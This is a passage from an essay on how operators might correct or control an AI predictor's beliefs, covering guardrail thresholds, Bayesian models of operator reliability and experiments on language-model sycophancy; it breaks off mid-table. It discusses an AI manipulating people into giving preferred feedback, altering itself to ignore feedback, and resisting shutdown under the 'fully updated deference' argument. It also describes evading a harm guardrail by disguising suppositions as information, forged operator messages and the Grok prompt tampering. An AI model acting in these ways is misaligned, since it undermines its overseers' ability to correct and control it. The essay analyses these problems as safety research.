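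Demski did not answer this objection, which is the last comment in the discussion, but his earlier replies are relevant to it. He argues that beliefs are a kind of decision, because they can change the world when people see them. Suppose shops stop selling C if the predictor forecasts that they will, and keep selling it if the predictor forecasts that they won't. Either forecast comes true, so the training loss favours neither. The commenter agrees that something has to choose between the forecasts in such cases, and does not object to feedback that only makes this choice, since it does not conflict with the loss.

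Demski also worries about a predictor that ignores its own influence. He grants that it would be relatively safe in some ways, but if many people trusted it, it could accidentally create harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. He would have the predictor tell users when several forecasts could each come true, leave important choices to people, and take some responsibility for choosing well. Bengio and colleagues would not train a predictor to take that responsibility, because consequence invariance forbids favouring an answer for its effects. The dispute matters for forecasts that people act on, but it does not help an operator who wants to overwrite the answer about toxicity, since C is toxic or harmless whatever the predictor forecasts.

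### Commands from the wrong person

The power to change any belief can do harm if the person using it is mistaken, is trying to sell a product, or has broken into the operator's account. Demski's post addresses part of this problem under the term "legitimacy". His system accepts all the feedback it has already received, but need not trust the feedback it expects to receive.

Expected feedback needs separate treatment because traders in the market can act on it in advance. If a trader foresees that the operator will push the price of "C is toxic" from 95 cents to 5 cents tomorrow, it can sell today, buy back tomorrow and gain 90 cents a share. Its sales lower the price today, before the operator has given a command or a reason. A system that pursues goals may also manipulate people into giving the feedback it prefers. Demski therefore wants developers to train the system to distrust feedback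 that it would get through manipulation.

This notion of legitimacy covers feedback that the system has corrupted, but not feedback that results from an honest mistake, a bribe or a stolen password. Developers could extend it to those cases, but the system would then have to judge its operators and could misjudge them. Demski recognizes a similar danger, that a system might alter itself to ignore future feedback it considers corrupt, which would be very bad if it was wrong about which feedback was legitimate. He leaves open whether a design can prevent this without giving the system a reason to manipulate people.

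The proposal is also circular. Operators who can change any belief can change the system's beliefs about which commands are legitimate, and so can an intruder with the same access. If nobody can change those beliefs, feedback is no longer complete.

Research on model editing has paid little attention to who is asking. As Hase and colleagues point out, a typical request consists of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" and a new answer such as "London." It does not identify the person making the request or give any evidence. Developers may want a model to accept corrections from them but resist an attacker who tries to remove its safety limits, or a user who presses it to accept a falsehood. The usual tests do not specify which requests a model should accept and which it should refuse.

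A case from 2025 shows how someone can misuse direct control. On 14 May, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions on the social network X. According to Space Daily, when one user asked how many times the television company HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then turned to the supposed genocide. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with each user's question. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

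xAI already had a review process for such changes, but it told the public that someone had circumvented it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. The company had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not disclose what had happened to the staff involved. The explanation comes from xAI itself. Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the topic, but a chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence of who wrote them.

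The person responsible altered Grok's instructions and not its weights. The incident shows that a channel for direct commands works for anyone who can reach it, but not that anyone changed what the network had learned. The channel also made the repair easy, since xAI could reverse the change by restoring the old text.

People noticed the change to Grok quickly because the chatbot raised the subject in answers about baseball and television. A new probability for a single compound would attract far less attention. After the incident, xAI promised further checks on prompt changes and published Grok's prompts on GitHub. Publishing a network's weights would not reveal an edited belief in the same way, because the weights are only numbers. Operators who can edit beliefs directly would need a separate log of who changed which answer, why, and what the answer was before. Someone who found a probability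 of 0.05 for compound C could then see that it was 0.95 based on the data and that a person had changed it.

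## The view that people should control the use of beliefs, not the beliefs

On this view, operators should control how a predictor's answers are used but leave the answers as its honest estimates. They could leave the probability that compound C is toxic at 0.95 and decide separately whether anyone may use C. They wouldn't need a log of edited beliefs, because they wouldn't edit any. Similarly, a company's board can approve a product against its toxicologist's advice without making her change her mind, and it can ban a product that she considers safe.

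The main argument comes from the commenter on Demski's post who thinks corrigibility is about desires, and that making an AI believe the sky is green is not a central example of it. A person can find a plan desirable without finding it plausible, or the reverse, and the commenter thinks human brains keep these judgments separate for good reason. A system that also kept them separate could have accurate beliefs about biological weapons and still refuse to share them with someone who wanted to build one.

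Demski agreed about the refusal, but concluded that such a system needs some agency to decide what to tell people. Bengio and colleagues leave that decision to the code around the predictor, and that code must follow explicit criteria that people can audit.

### Believing and accepting

Philosophers use "acceptance" to mean relying on a claim that one may not believe. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, gives the example of a lawyer who thinks her client is guilty but accepts that he is innocent while she argues his case. Soter also quotes L. Jonathan Cohen's 1989 definition, on which accepting p means having "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p" as a premise.

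Cohen treats belief as an involuntary response that comes in degrees, and acceptance as an all-or-nothing decision. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), he asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors believe or what they accept. A newspaper story might convince a juror that the defendant is guilty, but the juror might still vote to acquit because the prosecution did not prove its case in court.

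In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992), Michael Bratman stresses that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. Belief does not normally vary this way. As Soter points out, it would be very odd to believe that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun on Tuesdays but not on Thursdays. A factory could therefore accept that C is toxic when it buys protective gloves, while its research department treats the question as open and pays for another assay, even though the predictor would give the same probability, 0.95, in both cases.

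Soter also explains that this can be hard to keep up, because someone who accepts a claim against their own belief has to stop the belief from having its usual effects on their reasoning and actions. This takes effort, and a distracted person may slip back into relying on the belief. Accepting for one afternoon that an unpunctual friend will arrive on time for lunch is fairly easy, but a parent who believes a child is lying about a serious matter will find it much harder to accept everything the child says about it, because that belief affects so many other thoughts and decisions.

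Operators who overrule a predictor face a similar problem. If the predictor considers C toxic, that belief also affects its forecasts of illness among painters, pollution from a paint factory and insurance claims against the manufacturer. A committee that decides to treat C as harmless overrules one answer, but the other forecasts are still based on the belief that C is probably toxic. Software can apply the committee's decision without lapses of attention, but only where a programmer has put a check.

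In Soter's example, someone who has blocked their belief that Joe stole some money could treat the thief's identity as unknown or accept that Amy did it. Similarly, an operator can withhold the predictor's answer or ask what the answer would be if a different claim were true.

### Supposing that C is harmless

The predictor answers a question with Q(y | x), its probability that the claim y is true if the context x is true. An operator can therefore include suppositions in the context as well as genuine information, to explore what would follow from a claim without changing how strongly the predictor believes it.

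The predictor can doubt the operator if the context contains "the operator said that C is harmless," but if the context contains "C is harmless," the predictor must answer as though this were true, however low a probability it assigns to the claim.

Suppose a company wants to put C in a paint. A painter who uses the paint has a 0.30 probability of injury if C is toxic and 0.01 if it is not. The predictor's honest forecast weighs these risks by the probability that C is toxic:

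0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.2855

The forecast is 0.01 on the assumption that C is harmless. The operator can ask for both numbers and publish them together, provided that each is labeled with its assumption. An operator who puts the probability of toxicity at 0.05 can also use it to combine the two forecasts, which gives an injury risk of 0.0245. This approach uses the predictor's information about injuries and keeps the disagreement about C visible.

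The supposition applies to only one question, so the next answer about C will be 0.95 again unless the operator repeats the supposition. The belief itself isn't edited, so there is no edit for anyone to undo or for later training to reverse.

However, a supposition can change more than the operator expects. If C is harmless, its positive assay must have been a false positive, so the probability of a false positive rises from 0.05 to 1. The predictor might then also trust the laboratory less when it answers a question about another compound in the same context. These conclusions follow reasonably from the supposition, but they would not help an operator who wants to know what would happen if chemists altered C to make it harmless, because the old assay could still have been right about the original compound. Exact Bayesian reasoning also cannot answer a question whose context has probability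 zero.

People can also turn the predictor into a planner by asking it to suppose something, which is the misuse that Wiblin pointed out. Demski's example is asking a very accurate predictor what someone does now, supposing they will soon own a super-powerful death ray. The answer would be a plan for getting one, so someone has to decide which answers the system may release.

### The guardrail and its threshold

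Bengio and colleagues assign this job to a guardrail, which uses the predictor itself to estimate the harm an answer might cause. The program code around the predictor asks for the probability of a harmful event H if the system releases the answer, and for its probability if the system withholds it. The code then compares the two on a scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

increase in risk = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld

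If the increase reaches a threshold α, the system returns the symbol "noprediction" instead of the answer. A negative difference counts as zero. For example, a threshold of about 1.1 makes the system withhold any answer whose release would at least triple the odds of harm.

Suppose the company asks whether a paint containing C would dry properly. It will use C if it gets an answer and abandon the plan if it doesn't. Let H be an injury to a particular painter, who has a 0.01 probability of injury even without C. Releasing the answer would raise that probability to 0.2855, multiplying the odds by about 40, so the guardrail withholds the answer.

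Now suppose the company adds "C is harmless" to the context of its question. If the guardrail's harm estimate also assumes this, the estimated risk is 0.01 whether or not the system releases the answer, and the guardrail lets the answer through. This could easily happen, since the context for the harm estimate typically includes the context of the original question, according to Bengio and colleagues. The code would need to remove suppositions before checking for harm but keep genuine information, such as a new laboratory report. That requires a way to tell the two apart, and a user who wants the answer has a reason to label a supposition as information.

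The guardrail's decision depends on the consequences of an answer, whereas the predictor's training must not depend on them. Bengio and colleagues see no contradiction, because the safety rule is in the surrounding code, where people can read it. The predictor's estimate for C remains 0.95 even when the system withholds an answer about the paint.

People also have to choose what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues leave this to the system's designers, who can describe the harmful event, H, in ordinary language. The researchers expect the predictor to allow for several interpretations of the description, but they admit that choosing the right event is very difficult. They say that a definition that could withstand a system optimizing against it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

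It is less clear who sets α. Bengio and colleagues describe it as "user-specified" and want it set conservatively, to allow for errors in the predictor's estimates. But the user could be a developer, a regulator or the paint company. A company setting its own threshold would only have to allow the odds of injury to rise by a factor of 41 for the answer about C to pass. It would be safer if someone who does not profit from the release set α.

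Because the threshold applies to relative changes in the odds, it can also block small increases in risk while allowing much larger ones. Under the tripling rule, the guardrail would block an answer that raised the probability of injury from 0.001 to 0.0031 but allow one that raised it from 0.30 to 0.40, although the second answer would lead to far more injuries.

Small increases can also accumulate. If ten released answers each doubled the odds of the same harm, none would reach the threshold, but together they would multiply the odds by 1,024. A probability of 0.01 would become about 0.91. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, A<sub>safe</sub>, on the extra risk from a series of answers. The rule for single answers does not guarantee that the series stays within this limit. They suggest giving the system a total risk budget shared across its answers, but leave the details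 to future work.

Withholding an answer must also be the safe choice. This is plausible for a new paint, since the company can keep selling the old one. It is less plausible if a child has swallowed some C and a doctor asks how to treat the poisoning. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold needs separate analysis where withholding an answer is itself risky.

### When the guardrail shares the mistake

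The most serious weakness of this approach is that the guardrail relies on the same predictor whose beliefs may be wrong. Suppose compound C is harmless and compound D is toxic, but a laboratory technician swapped their tubes, so C has D's positive result and D has C's negative result. If the predictor initially gave each compound a 0.5 probability of being toxic, it now gives C a probability of 0.95 and D 0.05.

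A company asks about a paint containing D, with the same risks of injury as before. The predictor forecasts 0.0245, and releasing the answer would multiply the odds of injury by only about 2.5. The guardrail allows this answer, although the true risk to the painter is 0.30, but blocks the answer about the harmless paint containing C.

A stricter threshold would only partly solve the problem. Withholding any answer that doubled the estimated odds of injury would stop the paint containing D, but it would also stop every similar paint whose new ingredient had passed one assay, and about 95 in 100 of those ingredients would be harmless. If the predictor were more confident in its mistake and put the probability that D is toxic at 0.001, releasing the answer would raise the estimated odds of injury by only 3 percent. A threshold low enough to withhold that answer would withhold almost every other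 answer too.

The guardrail works better when the predictor is unsure, because even a modest probability of toxicity raises the predicted risk of harm. It fails when the predictor is confident that something dangerous is safe, which is when operators most need to correct it.

Bengio and colleagues do not claim to solve this problem. They measure risk by the exact posterior in their safety theorem, and treat whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards as a separate question. If the data make the posterior probability that D is harmless too high, a system that releases the answer about D can count as safe under their definition even if painters are injured as a result. Repeating the check with another copy of the predictor would not help if both copies learned from the same mislabelled results.

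People outside the system can veto an answer that the guardrail has approved, but only if they know that something is wrong. Even without a mix-up, they cannot learn this from the predictor's probability alone. If a laboratory runs the assay on 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless compounds, about 50 of the toxic ones and 950 of the harmless ones will test negative. The predictor gives each of these 1,000 compounds a 0.05 probability of being toxic. Two toxicologists who see only that probability cannot pick out the 50 toxic ones, so requiring both to sign off would add little protection. They need other information, such as a report that a worker fell ill after handling D.

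Operators could make a veto less dependent on luck by retesting approved compounds with a different assay before anyone sells them. If the new assay detected 95 percent of toxic compounds and its errors were independent of the first assay's, it would catch about 47 or 48 of the 50. But this protection would come from new evidence, and withholding that evidence from the predictor would be wasteful.

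A veto alone leaves the false belief in place. If a toxicologist stops the paint because she suspects that D is toxic, the predictor still gives a probability of 0.05 that D is toxic, and another company that asks about putting D in a glue may get an answer based on that probability. She could tell the predictor about her suspicion, but this would only add a communication act to its data. It would protect the glue company's customers only if the predictor gave her word enough weight.

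## How far an operator's word should move the predictor

How much weight an operator's word deserves depends on how often operators are wrong and why. An operator who occasionally guesses is a different kind of source from one who always calls the company's products safe. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) analyses one of the simplest models of a fallible source. The model was built for scientific instruments, but psychologists have since used it to study how people judge testimony.

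### The effect of one assertion

In the model, a source is either fully reliable or fully unreliable, and the recipient of its reports does not know which. A fully reliable source always reports the truth. A fully unreliable source makes a given report with the same probability, which Bovens and Hartmann call *a*, whether or not the report is true, so its reports are uninformative.

Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.95 to the claim that compound C is toxic and 0.8 to the claim that the operator is reliable. An unreliable operator would say "not toxic" half the time, so *a* is 0.5. The operator now says that C is not toxic. The probability of hearing this is

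if C is harmless: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

if C is toxic: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

The statement is nine times as probable if C is harmless as if it is toxic, so the odds that C is toxic fall from 19:1 to 19:9, and the probability falls from 0.95 to 19/28, or 0.679. This is a large change for one sentence, but C is still more likely to be toxic than harmless under the predictor's updated beliefs.

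The statement also changes what the predictor believes about the operator. A reliable operator would call C harmless only if it were harmless, which had a probability of 0.05. An unreliable one would call it harmless with a probability of 0.5. The statement is therefore ten times as probable from an unreliable operator, so the odds that this operator is reliable fall from 4:1 to 4:10, and the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.286.

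Out of 1,000 situations like this one, the operator is reliable in 800. The compound is harmless in 40 of those 800, so reliable operators say "not toxic" 40 times. In the other 200 situations, the operator is unreliable and says "not toxic" 100 times, 95 times about a toxic compound and 5 times about a harmless one. The predictor therefore receives 140 "not toxic" reports, of which 95 are about toxic compounds and 40 come from reliable operators.

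### Why one disagreement costs so much trust

The predictor's trust in the operator falls because it had already assigned a high probability to a reliable person saying the opposite. In this model, trust falls whenever the claim's prior probability is lower than *a*, the probability that an unreliable speaker would make it. If the predictor had started with a probability of 0.5 that C was harmless, the same statement would have left trust at 0.8.

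An improbable claim does not always lower the witness's credibility. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, points out that a witness who reports the result of a fair lottery loses no credibility, although any particular result was very improbable. If there were 100,000 tickets, a reliable witness had a 1 in 100,000 chance of naming this ticket, because that was its chance of winning. An unreliable witness who picked a number at random had the same chance of naming it, so the report is no evidence about the witness's reliability. McGrew also notes that testimony can strongly support a claim even while it damages the witness's credibility. The operator's sentence about C lowers the operator's credibility, but it also raises the probability that C is harmless from 0.05 to 0.321.

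The value of *a* matters a great deal, and it depends on why an operator might be unreliable. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, distinguish expertise, the ability to give accurate information, from trustworthiness, the intention to give it. A carpenter may know all about wood and still recommend the wrong kind because she has a surplus to sell. If every unreliable operator called C harmless in order to sell it, *a* would be 1. The statement would then be only five times as probable if C is harmless as if it is toxic, and the predictor would stay at 0.79. If unreliable operators were usually cautious and said "not toxic" only one time in ten, the same statement would bring the predictor down to 0.32, even though the operator's reliability is 0.8 in both cases.

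The predictor can't observe which of these descriptions fits. Bengio and colleagues list people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs among the things nobody can observe directly, so the operator's motive is another latent variable.

Lost trust also affects later questions. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.95 that an unrelated compound, E, is toxic, and the operator says "E is not toxic." With trust at 0.286, the operator is only 1.8 times as likely to say this if E is harmless as if E is toxic, so the probability falls only to 0.913. Before the dispute about C, the same statement would have lowered it to 0.679.

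This is troubling if the operator was right about C, because the predictor has judged the operator by the belief the operator was trying to correct. If that belief came from a mislabelled tube, an operator who knows about the label loses as much trust as one who guessed. The operator loses more trust when the predictor is more confident in its mistake. Had the predictor put the probability that C was toxic at 0.999, the operator's statement would have cut trust from 0.8 to less than 0.01.

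Madsen and colleagues call this way of judging sources expectation-based updating. They consider it reasonable when nobody knows how a source's past claims turned out. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers had better evidence of the boy's reliability, because they could see that there was no wolf.

Operators could give the predictor the same advantage. Bovens and Hartmann's strategies for dealing with unreliable instruments include calibration, in which a scientist checks an instrument's readings against those of better ones. Suppose an operator has made ten statements about compounds that were each as likely to be toxic as not, and measurements have confirmed all ten. An unreliable speaker would get all ten right once in 1,024 attempts, so trust rises from 0.8 to above 0.999. If that operator then said that C was harmless, the probability of toxicity would fall to about 0.002,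 and trust would hardly change.

That result is too strong for any real operator, because a reliable source in this model never makes a mistake. A single proven error would therefore permanently reduce trust to zero. A more realistic expert might correctly classify 95 percent of toxic compounds and 95 percent of harmless ones. Her word would have a likelihood ratio of 19, the same as a negative assay, and would lower the predictor's probability from 0.95 to 0.5.

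### Repetition and a second speaker

An operator who fails to convince the predictor may repeat the statement. Whether repetition should help depends on what the model assumes about errors. Bovens and Hartmann assume that an unreliable source picks each report at random, independently of the others, and prove that a second matching report from the same source always adds support. In the example, a second "not toxic" lowers the probability of toxicity to 0.528 and raises trust to 0.444, because someone answering at random would have contradicted the first answer half the time. After ten identical statements, the probability of toxicity would be below 0.005.

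A faulty gauge might make a fresh error at each reading, but people rarely err this way. An operator who has misread a label will keep giving the same wrong answer, and so will one with a product to sell. If the error persists, the second statement was certain to follow the first whether or not C is toxic, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The predictor should therefore stay at 0.679 however often the operator repeats the claim. If it assumed fresh errors, any operator could convince it of a claim by repeating it enough times.

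A second operator who agrees with the first can add much more evidence. If she is equally reliable and her errors are independent of the first operator's, the likelihood ratios multiply to 81, and the odds of toxicity become 19:81, a probability of 0.19. Her agreement also raises trust in the first operator from 0.286 to 0.72. Agreement from a third independent operator would raise it to 0.87, higher than before the dispute. McGrew describes this as agreement between independent witnesses restoring the credibility that one of them lost.

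Madsen and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. Participants trusted a source less after it made an unlikely claim. Their trust recovered as more sources agreed, then fell again when they learned that the sources might share a background that affected their reliability, such as training at the same poor school. The model predicts all three changes, but this shows only how people judge sources, not that the model suits a particular group of operators.

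Two sources make "separate errors" if, once we know the fact they are reporting on, one source's report doesn't help us predict the other's. Bovens and Hartmann call such sources independent. Two honest toxicologists can meet this test and still often agree, because both have the facts right. Operators who both read the same wrong label fail it, and so do operators who talk to each other before they answer.

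The table shows how the result changes with the relationship between the statements. Trust means the probability that the first operator is reliable.

| What the predictor hears | Probability that C is toxic | Trust in the first operator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| One operator says "not toxic" | 0.679 | 0.286 |
| The same operator repeats it, with a persistent error if unreliable | 0.679 | 0.286 |
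| The same operator repeats it, with a fresh guess each time if unreliable | 0.528 | 0.444 |
| A second operator agrees, but always copies the first | 0.679 | 0.286 |
| A second operator agrees, and has a 0.5 probability of having copied | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| A second operator agrees, with separate errors | 0.19 | 0.72 |

Two operators with the same training could also be reliable or unreliable together but guess independently when unreliable. Their agreement would bring the predictor's probability to 0.528, the same as if one person had made the assertion twice with independent errors.

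A second report from the same speaker can be stronger evidence than a report from a second speaker. Bovens and Hartmann report that their model has surprising consequences for the common view that varied evidence gives stronger support. Suppose trust starts at only 0.2 and unreliable speakers say "not toxic" one time in ten. Two independent speakers who both said "not toxic" would lower the predictor's probability of toxicity from 0.95 to 0.61, whereas one speaker who said it twice would lower it to 0.42. The repetition is informative because a speaker answering at random would rarely say "not toxic" twice. This advantage disappears if a speaker's errors persist from one report to the next.

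A company that wants the predictor to call C harmless could therefore gain a lot by having ten employees say so, if the predictor mistook them for independent witnesses. The details attached to each communication act do not include who told whom, so the predictor would have to infer copying from clues such as identical wording or messages sent within minutes of each other.

### When the predictor already has the operator's evidence

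Even an honest expert's statement may add nothing if the predictor already has the evidence behind it. Suppose the operator calls C harmless only because a repeat assay came out negative. If the predictor already has that result, its probability that C is harmful is 0.5, and the operator's statement should leave it there. Applying the likelihood ratio of 9 as well would lower the probability to 0.1 by counting the same assay twice.

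Philosophers say in such cases that the evidence "screens off" the assertion. In symbols, with T for the claim that C is toxic, E for the evidence and A for the assertion,

P(T | E, A) = P(T | E)

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a hypothesis affects whether some test consequence holds, and the consequence and the source's reliability together determine the report. So anyone who knows for certain whether the consequence holds learns nothing more about the hypothesis from the report.

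A predictor trained on most of the published research on toxicity may already have the evidence behind much of what operators say. A toxicologist's opinion would then count only to the extent that it reflected something the predictor lacked, such as an unpublished result or twenty years of handling similar compounds. That experience would still be evidence even if she could not put it into words.

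Screening off also requires the predictor to have drawn every relevant conclusion from its evidence. A trained network may not have done so, and a chemist who looks at the same data might notice something it missed. Her conclusion would then be evidence about what the data support.

A similar argument about values is called "the problem of fully updated deference." The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's AI alignment group at the University of California, Berkeley. They disagree about AI agents that try to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. If such an agent sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button, it can infer that it has misunderstood their preferences, which gives it a reason to let them press the button.

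The objection is that the agent would do better by its own standards to learn all it can from watching people and then pursue its best estimate of their preferences without them. Once it has fully updated, their wish to shut it down gives it no new information, so it no longer has a reason to defer. If it expects to reach that point, it may resist shutdown from the start. The agent may also be uncertain about the wrong thing. In the essay's example, an AI intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is.

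This argument is an imperfect analogy for factual beliefs. A predictor without goals has no reason to resist shutdown. It may also be right to stop deferring, since a predictor with a sound prior and all of the operator's evidence should not change its beliefs just because the operator is unhappy. The two problems are alike when the predictor's starting assumptions are wrong. If it cannot represent the true reason for an operator's objection, it will attribute the objection to something it can represent, such as confusion or a commercial motive, and trust the operator less.

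### When deference is rational

Everything so far has treated the operator's word as something to combine with other evidence. To defer is to use another person's probability in place of one's own. The logician Haim Gaifman gave this idea a standard form, often called the expert principle:

P(A | the expert's probability for A is x) = x

If the predictor treated the operator as an expert in this sense, learning that she put the probability that C is toxic at 0.05 would move its own probability to 0.05, whatever it had been before. This makes sense if she has all of the predictor's evidence and more, and reasons at least as well, but less sense if she has never seen the positive assay.

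The philosopher Adam Elga handles that second situation by distinguishing experts from "gurus". A guru has good judgement but lacks some of your information, so you should adopt the opinion she would have if she knew what you know. An operator could act as a guru by reading the predictor's evidence about C before giving her number.

Elga also has a rule for disagreements that helps with the circular judgement described earlier. Your confidence that you are right should match the probability you would have given, before working through the disputed question, to being right in a disagreement under these circumstances. Under this rule, you can't use your disputed reasoning as a reason to dismiss the other person.

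Developers could apply a version of this rule by keeping a record of past disagreements. The reliability model implies that in 140 cases where the predictor said 0.95 and an operator said "not toxic," about 95 of the compounds (0.679 × 140) should be toxic. If later measurements found only 40, then either the predictor's probabilities or its estimate of operators' reliability would be wrong. For the next such compound, if nothing else distinguished it, a probability near 40/140, or 0.29, would be better supported than 0.679.

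Gaifman's principle has a technical problem with experts who doubt themselves. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call an expert modest if she is less than certain that she deserves deference. Let F be the claim that the probabilities worth deferring to are exactly hers, and suppose she gives F a probability of 0.9. If the predictor supposes that F is true, it must give F a probability of 1, but Gaifman's principle requires it to use her probability of 0.9.

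A common fix is to adopt the probabilities she would have if she learned that F was true. This avoids the contradiction, but Dorst and colleagues object that it lets you "defer" to someone you regard as an anti-expert. They propose that you count as deferring to someone if, for every decision, you would rather use her opinions than your own. They show that this is equivalent to always expecting her estimates to be more accurate than yours.

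You can defer in this sense without copying the expert's number. For example, suppose 80 percent of the compounds that a cautious toxicologist rates at 0.75 are toxic, as are 20 percent of those she rates at 0.25. Someone who would otherwise give every compound 0.5 will do at least as well on average by using her probabilities for any decision, even though they are slightly off. Deferring to an overconfident toxicologist is riskier. If only 60 percent of the compounds she rates at 0.95 are toxic, a company that bans compounds only when their probability of being toxic is above 0.9 would ban too many by following her.

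The accuracy condition helps to explain why the predictor should take the original operator's verdict into account but not simply adopt it. A common measure of error is the squared difference between a probability and the truth, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. Under the predictor's own probabilities, its answer of 0.95 has an expected error of 0.0475 before the operator speaks. Her verdict, read as a probability of 0 or 1, has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, so its expected error is 0.1. Combining the two by Bayes' rule gives a lower expected error than either alone, about 0.036. If the predictor had started at 0.5, its own expected error would have been 0.25, and even adopting her verdict outright would have reduced it.

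### Trust fixed by decree

Developers might not want the predictor to estimate for itself how reliable the people in charge of it are. They could set the operator's reliability by hand and prevent the predictor from changing it. Researchers have measured a separate question, how readily present language models yield to users (see the section on how present language models weigh what people tell them).

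A reliability of 1 means the operator is never wrong, so when the operator calls C harmless, the probability that C is toxic drops from 0.95 to 0, and no later assay can raise it. This has the same drawbacks as storing the operator's statements as facts. A fixed reliability of 0.99 avoids that extreme, but a single statement from one person still lowers the probability to about 0.09. An operator who had been wrong about twenty compounds in a row would have just as much influence over the next one.

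A forged message would have the same influence. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries and prompt injection from their safety argument, but the way their design records messages makes forgery especially hard to handle. If contextualization stores a forgery as "the operator said that C is not toxic," the predictor can doubt the claim but not that the operator made it. It would be more careful to record that a message arrived from the operator's account and let the predictor infer who wrote it.

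Even a small probability of forgery limits how far a message can move the predictor. Suppose the operator is infallible, but one message in 100 under the operator's name is a forgery, and every forgery says "not toxic." The likelihood ratio can't exceed 100, and C falls to 0.16 instead of 0. The predictor would also assign a probability of about 0.17 to the message being a forgery.

An authenticated channel reduces that risk. For example, the operator could sign messages with a secret cryptographic key, so that anyone could check that they came from the key's holder. If this cut forgeries to one in 10,000, a message from the infallible operator would bring C to about 0.002. The benefit is much smaller for the ordinary operator with a reliability of 0.8, whose message would bring C to 0.697 with one forgery in 100 and to 0.679 with none. Authentication is most valuable when the predictor trusts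 the operator most. It doesn't protect against honest mistakes, stolen keys or bribes, and it doesn't determine which commands are legitimate.

Another possibility is a floor under trust, so that the predictor could lower its estimate of the operator's reliability, but never below, say, 0.6. After the dispute about C, the operator's word on compound E would then have a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of 1.8. This would stop a confidently mistaken predictor from ignoring the people who could correct it. It would not give the original statement about C more weight, because the predictor weighed that statement with trust at 0.8, which is above the floor.

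But the floor would protect careless operators and intruders as well as competent operators. Someone who controlled three accounts that the predictor believed to be independent could shift the odds by a factor of at least 64, which for C would mean a fall from 0.95 to 0.23 or lower. Whenever the floor applied, the predictor's answers would also no longer be its posterior. Developers could get a similar effect within Bayes' rule by choosing a prior on which a person's reliability about one compound is only weak evidence of their reliability about the next, but they would then be editing the prior (see the section on changing the prior).

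Asking operators for their reasons and data avoids most of these difficulties. Suppose the operator says, "I repeated the assay and it was negative," instead of "C is not toxic." If the predictor has only the operator's word for this, the probability that C is toxic falls to 0.756, a smaller drop than the bare verdict caused, because the assay could be wrong even if the operator is truthful. Trust in the operator also falls less, to 0.432. But someone can now check the operator's claim. If the laboratory's instrument supplies the negative result as a factual record, the probability that C is toxic falls to 0.5. Trust rises to 0.889, above where it started, because the record shows that the operator reported the assay correctly.

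An operator who can supply the measurement changes the answer more than her word alone would, and gains trust by doing so. An operator who disputes the predictor's account of a dead ruler's motives has no measurement to offer, but she can point to the documents behind her view so that the predictor can check whether it has already counted them. Beyond that, her influence has to depend on how often she has been right about questions that someone could settle.

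## How present language models weigh what people tell them

Bengio and colleagues have not yet reported tests of their full predictor, so the evidence on how AI systems respond to people's claims comes from ordinary language models. These models are not Bayesian predictors of the proposed kind, so the experiments show what ordinary training produces but not how the proposed design would behave.

Ordinary training seems to produce two opposite errors. Models give up correct answers because someone contradicts them, and they keep learned answers despite good evidence against them in the prompt.

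### Giving way to a false claim

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model endorses a user's false claim that it would otherwise reject. The usual explanation is that training rewards models for pleasing people. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models may instead give too much weight to any claim in the prompt, whoever makes it.

One experiment added a sentence in favour of a wrong option to multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly. The sentence attributed that option to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool. The models tested were GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

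The models followed false claims from every kind of source. They followed experts and reference works far more often than they followed the user, and they followed the user somewhat more often than an unnamed friend. When the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 20, 50 or 90 percent, the models adopted the wrong option more often at higher stated accuracies. When a professor and the user backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer chose the professor's option more often than the user's. Better sources should have more influence, so the models at least adjust in the right direction.

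However, in most of these prompts the professor or textbook existed only in the user's message. When a user reported that a tool had returned an answer, most models shifted toward that answer nearly as much as when the tool itself returned it. This is reasonable if users are much more reliable about what a tool displayed than about the answer itself, as honest users may be. But a company that wanted a model to call compound C harmless could exploit this by attributing that claim to a toxicology textbook.

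Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models were trying to please their audience. They told a model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. They used a separate task, in which the best choice depended on who would see the response, to check that the models could take the audience into account. The result counts against deliberate flattery, but training that rewards agreement could still have left a habit of agreeing that persists when the user won't see the answer.

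In a further comparison, half of the questions were ones the models had first answered wrongly, and for these the added sentence gave the correct answer. The table shows how often two of the models adopted the suggested answer.

| Model | Suggestion from the user | Suggestion from a source described as trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
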